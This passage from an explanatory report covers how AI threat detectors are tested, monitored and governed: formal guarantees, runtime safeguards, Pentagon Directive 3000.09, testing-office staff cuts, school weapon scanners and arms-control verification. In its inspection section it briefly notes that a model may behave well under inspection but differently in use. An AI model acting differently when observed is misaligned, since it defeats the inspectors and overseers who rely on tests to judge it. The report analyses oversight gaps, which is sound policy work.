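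They also tested a simulated car that had to climb a hill using position estimates from camera images. The guaranteed success rate was 99.9 per cent, but at the starting points they report, the car was already near the top and at or near full speed. Larger problems produce maps too big for the model checker. The guarantee also depends on how finely the engineers divide the space. In the first task, halving the width of the tiles raised the guarantee from 3.6 to 99.98 per cent.

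The same reasoning could apply to the Ukrainian drone network. If engineers knew the microphones' error rates and how crews respond, they could calculate an upper limit on the probability that a crew fires at a civilian aircraft. The limit would be only as reliable as the measured error rates, so engineers would need the tests from the previous section for this kind of proof.

### DARPA's search for guarantees

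DARPA, the US military's research agency, wants guarantees that would cover generative AI. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* describes a programme of the same name (AIQ) that will test whether mathematics can show what an AI system is able to do, when it will or will not do it, and why. DARPA argues that current tests resemble quizzes for people, and that a model's answers might change if the questions were reworded. The research institute SRI International received an AIQ contract on 15 May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), a copy of the official award notice.

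The programme divides the work sensibly. Some teams develop theories that predict a model's outputs with formal guarantees, and the software company Kitware tests the predictions on full-scale models under a $3.7 million contract. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes both MAGNET, a toolkit for these tests, and a workshop paper on "evaluation cards", which record what a developer claims about a system and under what conditions, so that an evaluator can check it. This is useful groundwork for testing guarantees, but it does not itself provide one. DARPA's programme page lists aims but no results.

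### Running the model that passed the tests

A sound proof or test result may no longer apply once engineers move a network from the computer where they developed it to the one in the field. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In a common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. To make a network run faster on a phone or aboard an aircraft, engineers may also store its parameters as 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values.

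A joint group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is preparing ED-324, a draft standard for this problem in civil aviation. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard divides development into two parts. Developers first design, train and test the model. They then write an unambiguous description of it, build the aircraft version from that description, and show that this version keeps the properties of the tested model. If they succeed, they do not have to repeat all the original tests.

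The version on the aircraft may differ slightly from the tested model. If the designers can accept an error of at most 0.05, and the tested model's largest error was 0.03, the outputs of the two versions may differ by up to 0.02 without the total error exceeding the limit. For an alarm with a threshold of 0.8, engineers could count the test recordings whose scores are close enough to 0.8 for rounding to change the result. If the two versions' scores never differ by more than 0.001, and 20 of 100,000 recordings score between 0.799 and 0.801, rounding can change at most 20 results.

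Valot and colleagues, of Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace research centre ONERA, describe four levels of similarity between versions of a model. Two versions may share only the mathematical formulas, or also the number formats, the order of operations and the way the hardware carries them out. At the last level, every output is identical. They report that models in their industrial examples kept the required properties even with less precise numbers or on an embedded computer. However, they compare the versions on test data, so an unusual input could still produce a larger difference.

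The draft covers only models that do not learn during use, in systems whose failure would have "Major" or "Minor" effects. Aviation has two categories for worse effects, "Hazardous" and "Catastrophic", and a false warning of a nuclear attack would be "Catastrophic". A faithful copy also reproduces the original model's mistakes. But the basic demand is reasonable for any threat detector, and engineers can meet it with existing methods.

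Rounding also affects formal proofs, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to a limit may count as valid or invalid depending on how a computer does the calculation. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter property than they need.

### Checks while the detector is running

None of these guarantees covers conditions that the engineers left out, so a detector in use needs separate checks, which are sometimes wrong too.

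| Safeguard | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Input monitor | Flags recordings unlike the training data | Passes an unfamiliar sound, or flags ordinary ones |
| Plausibility check | Rejects tracks that break physical limits | Rejects a new weapon that exceeds the old limits |
| Backup detector | Applies a simpler rule to the same event | Misses faint targets, or shares the main detector's error |
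| Abstention | Reports "cannot tell" and passes the case to a person | Sends people too many cases |
| Logging | Keeps data for later investigation | Omits the cases that nobody noticed |
| Withdrawal criterion | Takes the detector out of service after too many errors | Removes a good detector, or keeps a bad one |

Input monitors can differ widely in how many unfamiliar inputs they miss. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant compared a simple monitor based on confidence scores with one called ODIN, setting each to wrongly flag 5 per cent of familiar photographs. The simple monitor missed 34.7 per cent of the unfamiliar photographs, and ODIN missed 4.3 per cent. The unfamiliar photographs came from a different collection and were fairly easy to tell from the familiar ones. In *Misbehaviour Prediction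 for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested a monitor in a driving simulator, where it predicted 77 per cent of a self-driving program's failures up to six seconds in advance.

A false-flag rate of 5 per cent is normal in such research, but it would make a monitor useless on the Ukrainian poles. At one decision a second, the monitor on each pole would flag 4,320 ordinary windows a day. A practical monitor would have to combine many windows or run only when the detector is about to raise an alarm.

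Plausibility checks require fewer resources because they use physical knowledge instead of training data. A simple rule could have flagged the erratic missile counts of June 1980, since real missiles do not vanish and return in greater numbers. However, a rule based on ballistic paths might reject a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon, one of the targets armed forces want AI to find.

A backup detector's value depends on how engineers combine it with the main one. Suppose a learned detector misses 1 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, while a conventional backup misses 12 per cent and raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000, and their errors are independent. If both must detect an attack before the system raises an alarm, false alarms almost disappear, but the pair misses 13 per cent of attacks. If a detection by either is enough, the pair misses only 0.12 per cent,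 with slightly more false alarms than the learned detector alone. A warning centre that responds in stages could use both rules.

Armed forces rarely publish error rates for their backup systems, but a fatal civilian accident shows what can happen without a backup. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with built-in emergency braking, which Uber's system disabled whenever the car was driving itself. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation, the built-in braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 cases. Uber had also built a one-second delay into its own emergency response to reduce the effect of false alarms.

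Abstention reduces errors by leaving the hardest cases to people. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv (2017) limited a network's errors on a large collection of photographs to 2 per cent by having it abstain on about 40 per cent of them. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. An analyst with a queue of satellite images can work through the cases left over, but a missile-warning officer with two minutes may not be able to. Abstention can also alarm officers, who may suspect that an enemy has interfered with the sensor.

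Logs should include the input, the software version, the score, the threshold, any flags and what the operator did, so that investigators can replay a false alarm. Investigators also need a random sample of recordings that raised no alarm to find the threats the system missed. Keeping everything would be expensive, since at a typical rate of 32 kilobytes a second, 14,000 microphones produce about 39 terabytes a day. But if the system keeps only one in 1,000 of the windows that raised no alarm, a drone that it misses for a full minute has only a 6 per cent chance of appearing in the log.

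Commanders should set withdrawal criteria before the detector enters service, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse its errors. Suppose a drone detector is allowed an average of two false alarms a week, and the unit will switch it off after any week with six or more. If false alarms occur independently, a detector that averages two a week will reach six by chance about once in 60 weeks. If its true rate has risen to six a week, the unit has a 55 per cent chance of switching it off in the first week and an 80 per cent chance within two. A lower cutoff would catch the problem sooner but remove good detectors more often. The unit also needs another way to detect drones while this one is switched off, or its commander will be tempted to ignore the rule.

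## Who tests these systems and what states can verify

A test plan or a withdrawal criterion protects people only if somebody has the authority and staff to enforce it. The rules for an American military detector depend first on whether it is part of a weapon.

### The Pentagon's rules for weapons

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The publicly available text is the January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an *autonomous* weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may first find and identify possible targets.

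Weapons of both kinds must go through "rigorous" verification and validation as well as realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The table applies these rules to five uses of a detector.

| Use of the detector | Directive's tests | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
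| Microphones send a drone's track to a gun crew | Probably not required, since the network is not a weapon | Not required |
| A gun sight marks drones and a soldier picks one | Required | Not required |
| A gun defends a base by itself while an operator can stop it | Required | Not required |
| A drone searches an area and attacks vehicles by itself | Required | Required twice |
| Software warns of a missile attack | Not required | Not required |

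The exemption for base defence matters most for false alarms. It covers supervised weapons that protect crewed ships and staffed bases from very fast or very large attacks. Patriot and Aegis appear to fit that description, and their crews have shot down an airliner and three friendly jets. The exemption makes sense because a crew under missile attack needs a weapon that reacts in seconds, but it could also allow a new learned classifier in a familiar type of weapon to enter service without senior review.

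The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyberspace tools or systems that are not weapons. That excludes missile-warning software, network intrusion detectors and probably the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would close much of the gap in coverage, since an error early in the chain can kill people even if a separate weapon fires.

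The directive also does not set an error rate or a number of trials. It requires "sufficient confidence" that failures are rare, and programmes must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for reliability. Until somebody sets a threshold, one programme could claim sufficient confidence after 300 error-free trials and another after 3 million.

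The rules for updates are similarly open to interpretation. Testers must check that a change has not degraded "critical safety features", and a previously approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings "substantially differ". The directive does not specify whether retraining on 10,000 new images counts as a substantial difference. It also requires proof that developers can reprogram the system quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Quick reprogramming is useful after a false alarm, but each quick correction produces a detector that nobody has fully tested.

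The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in an urgent case. The waiver clause does not mention the directive's separate section on testing, so a weapon that skips the review should still go through the tests.

### Revisions and a bill in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text since.

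A yearly review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast. The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to what a hurried review might remove. He asked Hegseth how the department would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

The existing safeguards are also easier to set aside than they look. The January AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements not set by statute, as Kane and Chaudhry explain. The board could apparently waive the tests required by Directive 3000.09, because the directive is department policy and not a statute.

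A bill in Congress would change that. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the yearly defence bill on 10 June. The draft would write the directive's review process into law, along with testing criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository may be the bill's most useful provision for threat detection, because the public learned of the Chinese ship episode only through anonymous sources.

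The draft largely follows an earlier bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Their bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) extends review to "supporting artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, which could include software such as Maven. The committee's draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it would still allow AI to produce the warning on which a president bases that decision. Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, according to *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026).

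### Where the rules bind and where they advise

The Pentagon's general rules for buying and testing equipment still apply to a detector that is not part of a weapon. Defense Department Instruction 5000.89 sets the testing policy, and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) publishes separate guidance on testing AI.

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined how these documents fit together. They invented a programme called Targeting AI, which combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person. They followed it through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software, and compared it with an ordinary flight-planning program. For each of five concerns, Lugo rated the rules "explicit", "partial" or "absent".

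| Concern | Rating | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | Staff must find the CDAO's guidance and apply it |
| Data | Partial | How to record where training data came from and how good the labels are |
| Security and traceability | Partial | How to link each release to its data, model and settings |
| Updates | Partial | When a drop in performance requires retraining |
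| Human oversight | Partial | At which decision point reviewers check it |

Testing received the only "explicit" rating, and only because Lugo counted the CDAO's guidance. The binding instructions require every programme to write a test strategy. They encourage automated tests that staff can repeat after each change, which suits the flight planner. They are less specific about how to judge a system whose performance varies with its surroundings. The CDAO's documents cover this, but an office that overlooks them could write a compliant test strategy that treats a learned detector like ordinary software.

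The gap in traceability would matter most after an accident. If a detector mislabelled an airliner, investigators might be unable to tell whether the cause was poisoned data, a bad update or another supplier's faulty component.

The study is limited because its programme is fictional, one person did all the rating, and written rules are weak evidence of what programme offices do. Its list of documents also omits Manual 5000.101, which the Pentagon issued in December 2024 on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual may make some of the testing advice firmer, but it would not fill the gaps in data and traceability.

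Britain's main rulebook, Joint Service Publication 936, applies to defence AI in general and not only to weapons, so unlike Directive 3000.09 it would cover a missile-warning classifier. The allies also describe human involvement differently. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, compares their wording: "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the United States, "appropriate human oversight" in Britain, and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO's principles. A tester could not determine from any of these phrases whether two minutes in front of a screen is enough human involvement.

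NATO's principles also call for testing throughout a system's life, but the alliance leaves most of it to its members. Neither Britain nor NATO routinely publishes error rates for the detectors it uses.

### How many people are left to check

Congress created the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The armed services run most of the tests themselves, but the office approves test plans for major programmes, evaluates the results and reports to Congress. Its oversight matters most when a service wants its own system to pass.

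In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that no law required and cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit that Congress requested, gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
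| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives a higher starting point of 126 posts, 106 of them filled, but the same low of 30. By January the office had regained some posts, especially in the space and strategic area, which presumably includes missile warning. Land warfare had regained only one of the 15 posts it lost.

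The office also oversees fewer programmes, down from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to GAO. Some programmes had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. When it had 265 programmes and 89 posts, there were about three programmes per post. The ratio for 173 programmes was almost six in June 2025 and about four in January 2026. Each assessor's load is higher than these ratios because the posts include administrators.

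Staff told the GAO's auditors that they had been assigned programmes in fields they did not know, and that troops were now more likely to get weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Their colleagues had just lost their jobs, which may have influenced their views, and the GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that oversight had missed. But undocumented shortcomings are hard to find, and the auditors themselves concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight. A stopped contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

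The Senate committee's draft would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous systems work "against adaptive adversaries". But the Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

The CDAO, which writes the guidance on AI testing, is short of people too. In February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI, the department's name for its effort to make AI safe and trustworthy, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, which cites a GAO report of 14 October. At the time the department counted 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The armed services and agencies do most of the daily work, but the three CDAO staff have to help them review these uses.

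The department's council for responsible AI also did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI, and that four parts of the department had problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staff shortage.

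### Speed against standards

The department argues that slow approval also leads to deaths. In October a spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force said the task force would not tolerate a "slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat was changing quickly (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A month later Hegseth issued a corrected version of guidance meant to shorten approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). He had defended the cuts to the test office on similar grounds and expected them to save $300 million a year, about 2 per cent of the $13.4 billion that Lugo and Davis give for the department's AI and autonomy portfolio in fiscal year 2026.

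There is a serious case for fielding new detectors quickly. Suppose 100 drones a month attack a base, the old detector misses 20 and a new one would miss 10. Delaying the new detector by six months for extra testing would let 60 more drones through. But the buyer needs testing to know that the new detector would miss only 10. If it actually misses 30, fielding it six months early would let through 60 more drones than keeping the old one.

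Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but they object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. On 1 May it raised the number of companies that may supply advanced AI models to its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators or test facilities. The June memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars, but assigned no office or money to it. They also warn that rushed testing can backfire, because troops tend to bypass a system they have learned not to trust.

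Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and some AI safety groups have borrowed terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", without keeping their strict meaning. In traditional safety engineering, public bodies first decided how much risk was acceptable, and engineers then had to show that a system stayed below that limit. For instance, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that nuclear power should never expose a person to more than about a one in 10,000 chance of death per year. Khlaaf and West find no comparable limit for military AI and fear that a supposed arms race with China is determining how much risk is accepted instead.

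They are right about the missing limit, as the wording of Directive 3000.09 shows, but they go too far in rejecting human performance as a measure of acceptable risk. A detector that replaces a sentry should at least make fewer dangerous errors than the sentry did, and a commander can use that comparison long before anyone agrees on a universal threshold. This is only a minimum requirement, because a machine can repeat one error at a thousand sites in the same night.

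### Scanners and gun-detection software

Airports have the strictest testing of civilian threat detectors in the United States. A federal laboratory in New Jersey tests screening equipment before the Transportation Security Administration uses it, and undercover testers later try to carry forbidden items through checkpoints. In 2015, the testers succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results reported by ABC News. Though the results were terrible, the tests did measure the performance of the officers as well as the machines.

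No federal agency has to approve a weapon scanner or gun-detection camera before a school buys one. The Department of Homeland Security reviews some security products under the SAFETY Act, which limits a supplier's liability after a terrorist attack. Suppliers apply voluntarily, and buyers may not see an error rate. Schools otherwise rely on the seller's figures, other customers or private test centres.

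One such centre, at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's scanner in 2021. BBC News reported the following year that the scanner had missed large knives in 42 per cent of 24 walk-throughs, and that the public version of the centre's report left this out. With so few trials, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 22 to 63 per cent. Even a rate of 22 per cent would matter to a school that had bought the scanner to keep out knives.

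The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, brought a case against Evolv in November 2024. It alleged that the company had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. The FTC said that a scanner in one school missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Staff raised the scanner's sensitivity afterwards, and the false-alarm rate reached 50 per cent.

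Evolv's settlement with the FTC forbids unsupported claims about what its scanners detect and how often they raise false alarms, and it lets some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv paid no fine, and the settlement does not require the scanners to reach any particular detection rate. The FTC can punish a seller for exaggerating, but it has little basis to act against one that describes a poor detector accurately. A school district could protect itself better by demanding a trial with planted weapons and a count of false alarms before signing a contract.

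### Inspectors can measure a missile but not a model

A government cannot send a tester to examine a rival's warning software. Arms control has usually relied on physical signs instead. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had a very similar first stage. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Warheads emit neutrons that pass through a missile's canister, so inspectors could tell the two missiles apart with a detector held outside it.

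Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* uses this example to explain why AI is harder to verify. No instrument can determine from a model's code or parameters whether it will escalate a conflict, and researchers who try to reverse-engineer neural networks have not agreed on a method for doing so. A model may also behave well under inspection but differently in use. The article proposes that states agree on what to share with inspectors, such as parameters, code, training data and logs, while protecting secrets. It also suggests monitoring how much computing power each state devotes to military AI, with safeguards against tampering.

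Shared inspection would help answer the narrow question of whether the model in use is the one that inspectors examined. A *cryptographic hash* is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters even one of the model's parameters. Inspectors could record the hash of the examined model and compare it with the hash of the model on the warning computer. They would have to trust the machine that calculates the hash, and they could still miss a changed threshold or a second program running alongside the model.

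A state has a strong reason to refuse more intrusive inspection. A rival who has a detector's parameters can search for camouflage or false signals that fool it, so the inspection could make the detector easier to defeat. Access also would not reveal how often the system will raise a false alarm in a crisis. The owner would need decades of error-free operation to know that rate, so it has no figure for an inspector to confirm.

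Monitoring computing power might work for the largest language models, but not for most detectors. Training VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, takes roughly 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. That is a millionth of the 10²⁵ operations above which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A single modern AI chip can do the training in less than a day, and a trained drone classifier may run on a phone.

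States have long had useful agreements on notifications and hotlines without inspecting each other's computers, so Help Net Security is too pessimistic in concluding that verification has to work before any agreement can rest on it. States can also check some of the conditions that make a false alarm dangerous. Satellites can often show whether mobile launchers are in their garrisons, and inspectors could in principle confirm that a state stores its warheads apart from its missiles. A state whose forces need hours to launch has time to discover a false alarm, whatever software produced it.

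There are now fewer inspectors to do this. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

### Agreements that need no access to software

The table lists the main existing measures that bear on false alarms or on AI in nuclear and autonomous weapons.

| Measure | What states undertake | Legal force | Can the other side check? |
|---|---|---|---|
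| US–Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | Report unidentified objects on missile-warning systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war | Binding | Only if it learns of the alarm some other way |
| US–Soviet launch notification agreement, 1988 | Give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches | Binding | Yes, with warning satellites |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Announce missile and space launches in advance | Political promise | Mostly, with satellites or radar |
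| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise | No |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Contact each other about AI incidents | No public treaty | Partly, by whether the other side answers |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Keep human control of these systems | Recommendation | No |
| UN decision on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Draft rules within two years | Starts a negotiation | No rules exist yet |

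Launch notification is the most practical measure because states can use satellites to check whether another state announces its launches as promised. Engineers who know the time and place of a launch in advance can also check whether their detector found the plume and classified it correctly.

A notice is useful only if it reaches the people monitoring the screens. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a scientific rocket that Norway had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin.

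States can also share warning data. Around New Year 2000, when governments feared that computers would mishandle the date, Russian and American officers in Colorado watched information from the US warning system together. In June 2000 the two countries agreed to build a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. Such a centre could let states share the time, place and direction of a launch without revealing how sensitive their sensors are.

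Another state's satellites, software and training data are more independent of a state's own warning system than most backups it could build for itself. They would be useful if an alarm seemed to show an attack from a third country, but much less so if the state supplying the data were the suspected attacker. Its officials would deny a launch as readily during an attack as at any other time, so by Bayes' rule their denial should barely change the estimated probability of an attack. Years of shared data that matched the receiver's own sensor readings would make a sudden lie easier to spot.

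The United States and China had no comparable arrangement for AI until recently. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that, after a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. In a case like that of the Chinese ship, officials in Washington could use the channel to ask about a cargo before anyone boarded. They would have to check China's answer, but the delay alone might give someone time to read the original intelligence.

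Exchanging test standards would be another modest step. Governments could compare how they count false alarms, how long they run a detector silently and when they require a new test after retraining, without sharing models or test results. Neither side could confirm that the other follows its stated standards, but each would at least know what to ask after an incident. A 2023 US-led political declaration on military AI already commits its signatories to rigorous testing, though neither China nor Russia has joined it.

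### Pledges of human control

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject more broadly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*).

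These pledges usefully rule out a machine that launches missiles on its own, but they do little about false alarms. A president who orders a launch because a detector wrongly reports an attack has kept the pledge, since a person made the decision. The United States, Britain and France used better wording in 2022, when they promised human involvement in all actions critical to "informing" decisions on nuclear use as well as executing them. That plausibly covers warning systems, but giving an officer two minutes to approve a machine's warning might satisfy it.

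*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, SIPRI, 2025) finds broad agreement on human control but no shared definition of it. Governments have not specified which actions a person must perform. They also disagree about what nuclear command, control and communications includes. The American definition covers awareness of an attack, while the Chinese term refers mainly to the software and applications of command systems. Two governments could therefore sign the same commitment and disagree about whether it applies to a warning satellite.

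Su and colleagues recommend that nuclear-armed states identify the specific features of AI systems they find destabilising, and start with easy goals. A promise to keep assessments of satellite and radar data separate would be a good first goal. Outsiders could not check compliance, but the promise would be precise enough for officers to know when they were breaking it.

In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against it, and Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, even on states that vote for them.

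Governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that governments left open whether the text will be legally binding, that Russia has resisted binding rules, and that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons by whether they select and attack targets themselves. If the experts use the same definition, the rules will not cover detectors that only advise a person.
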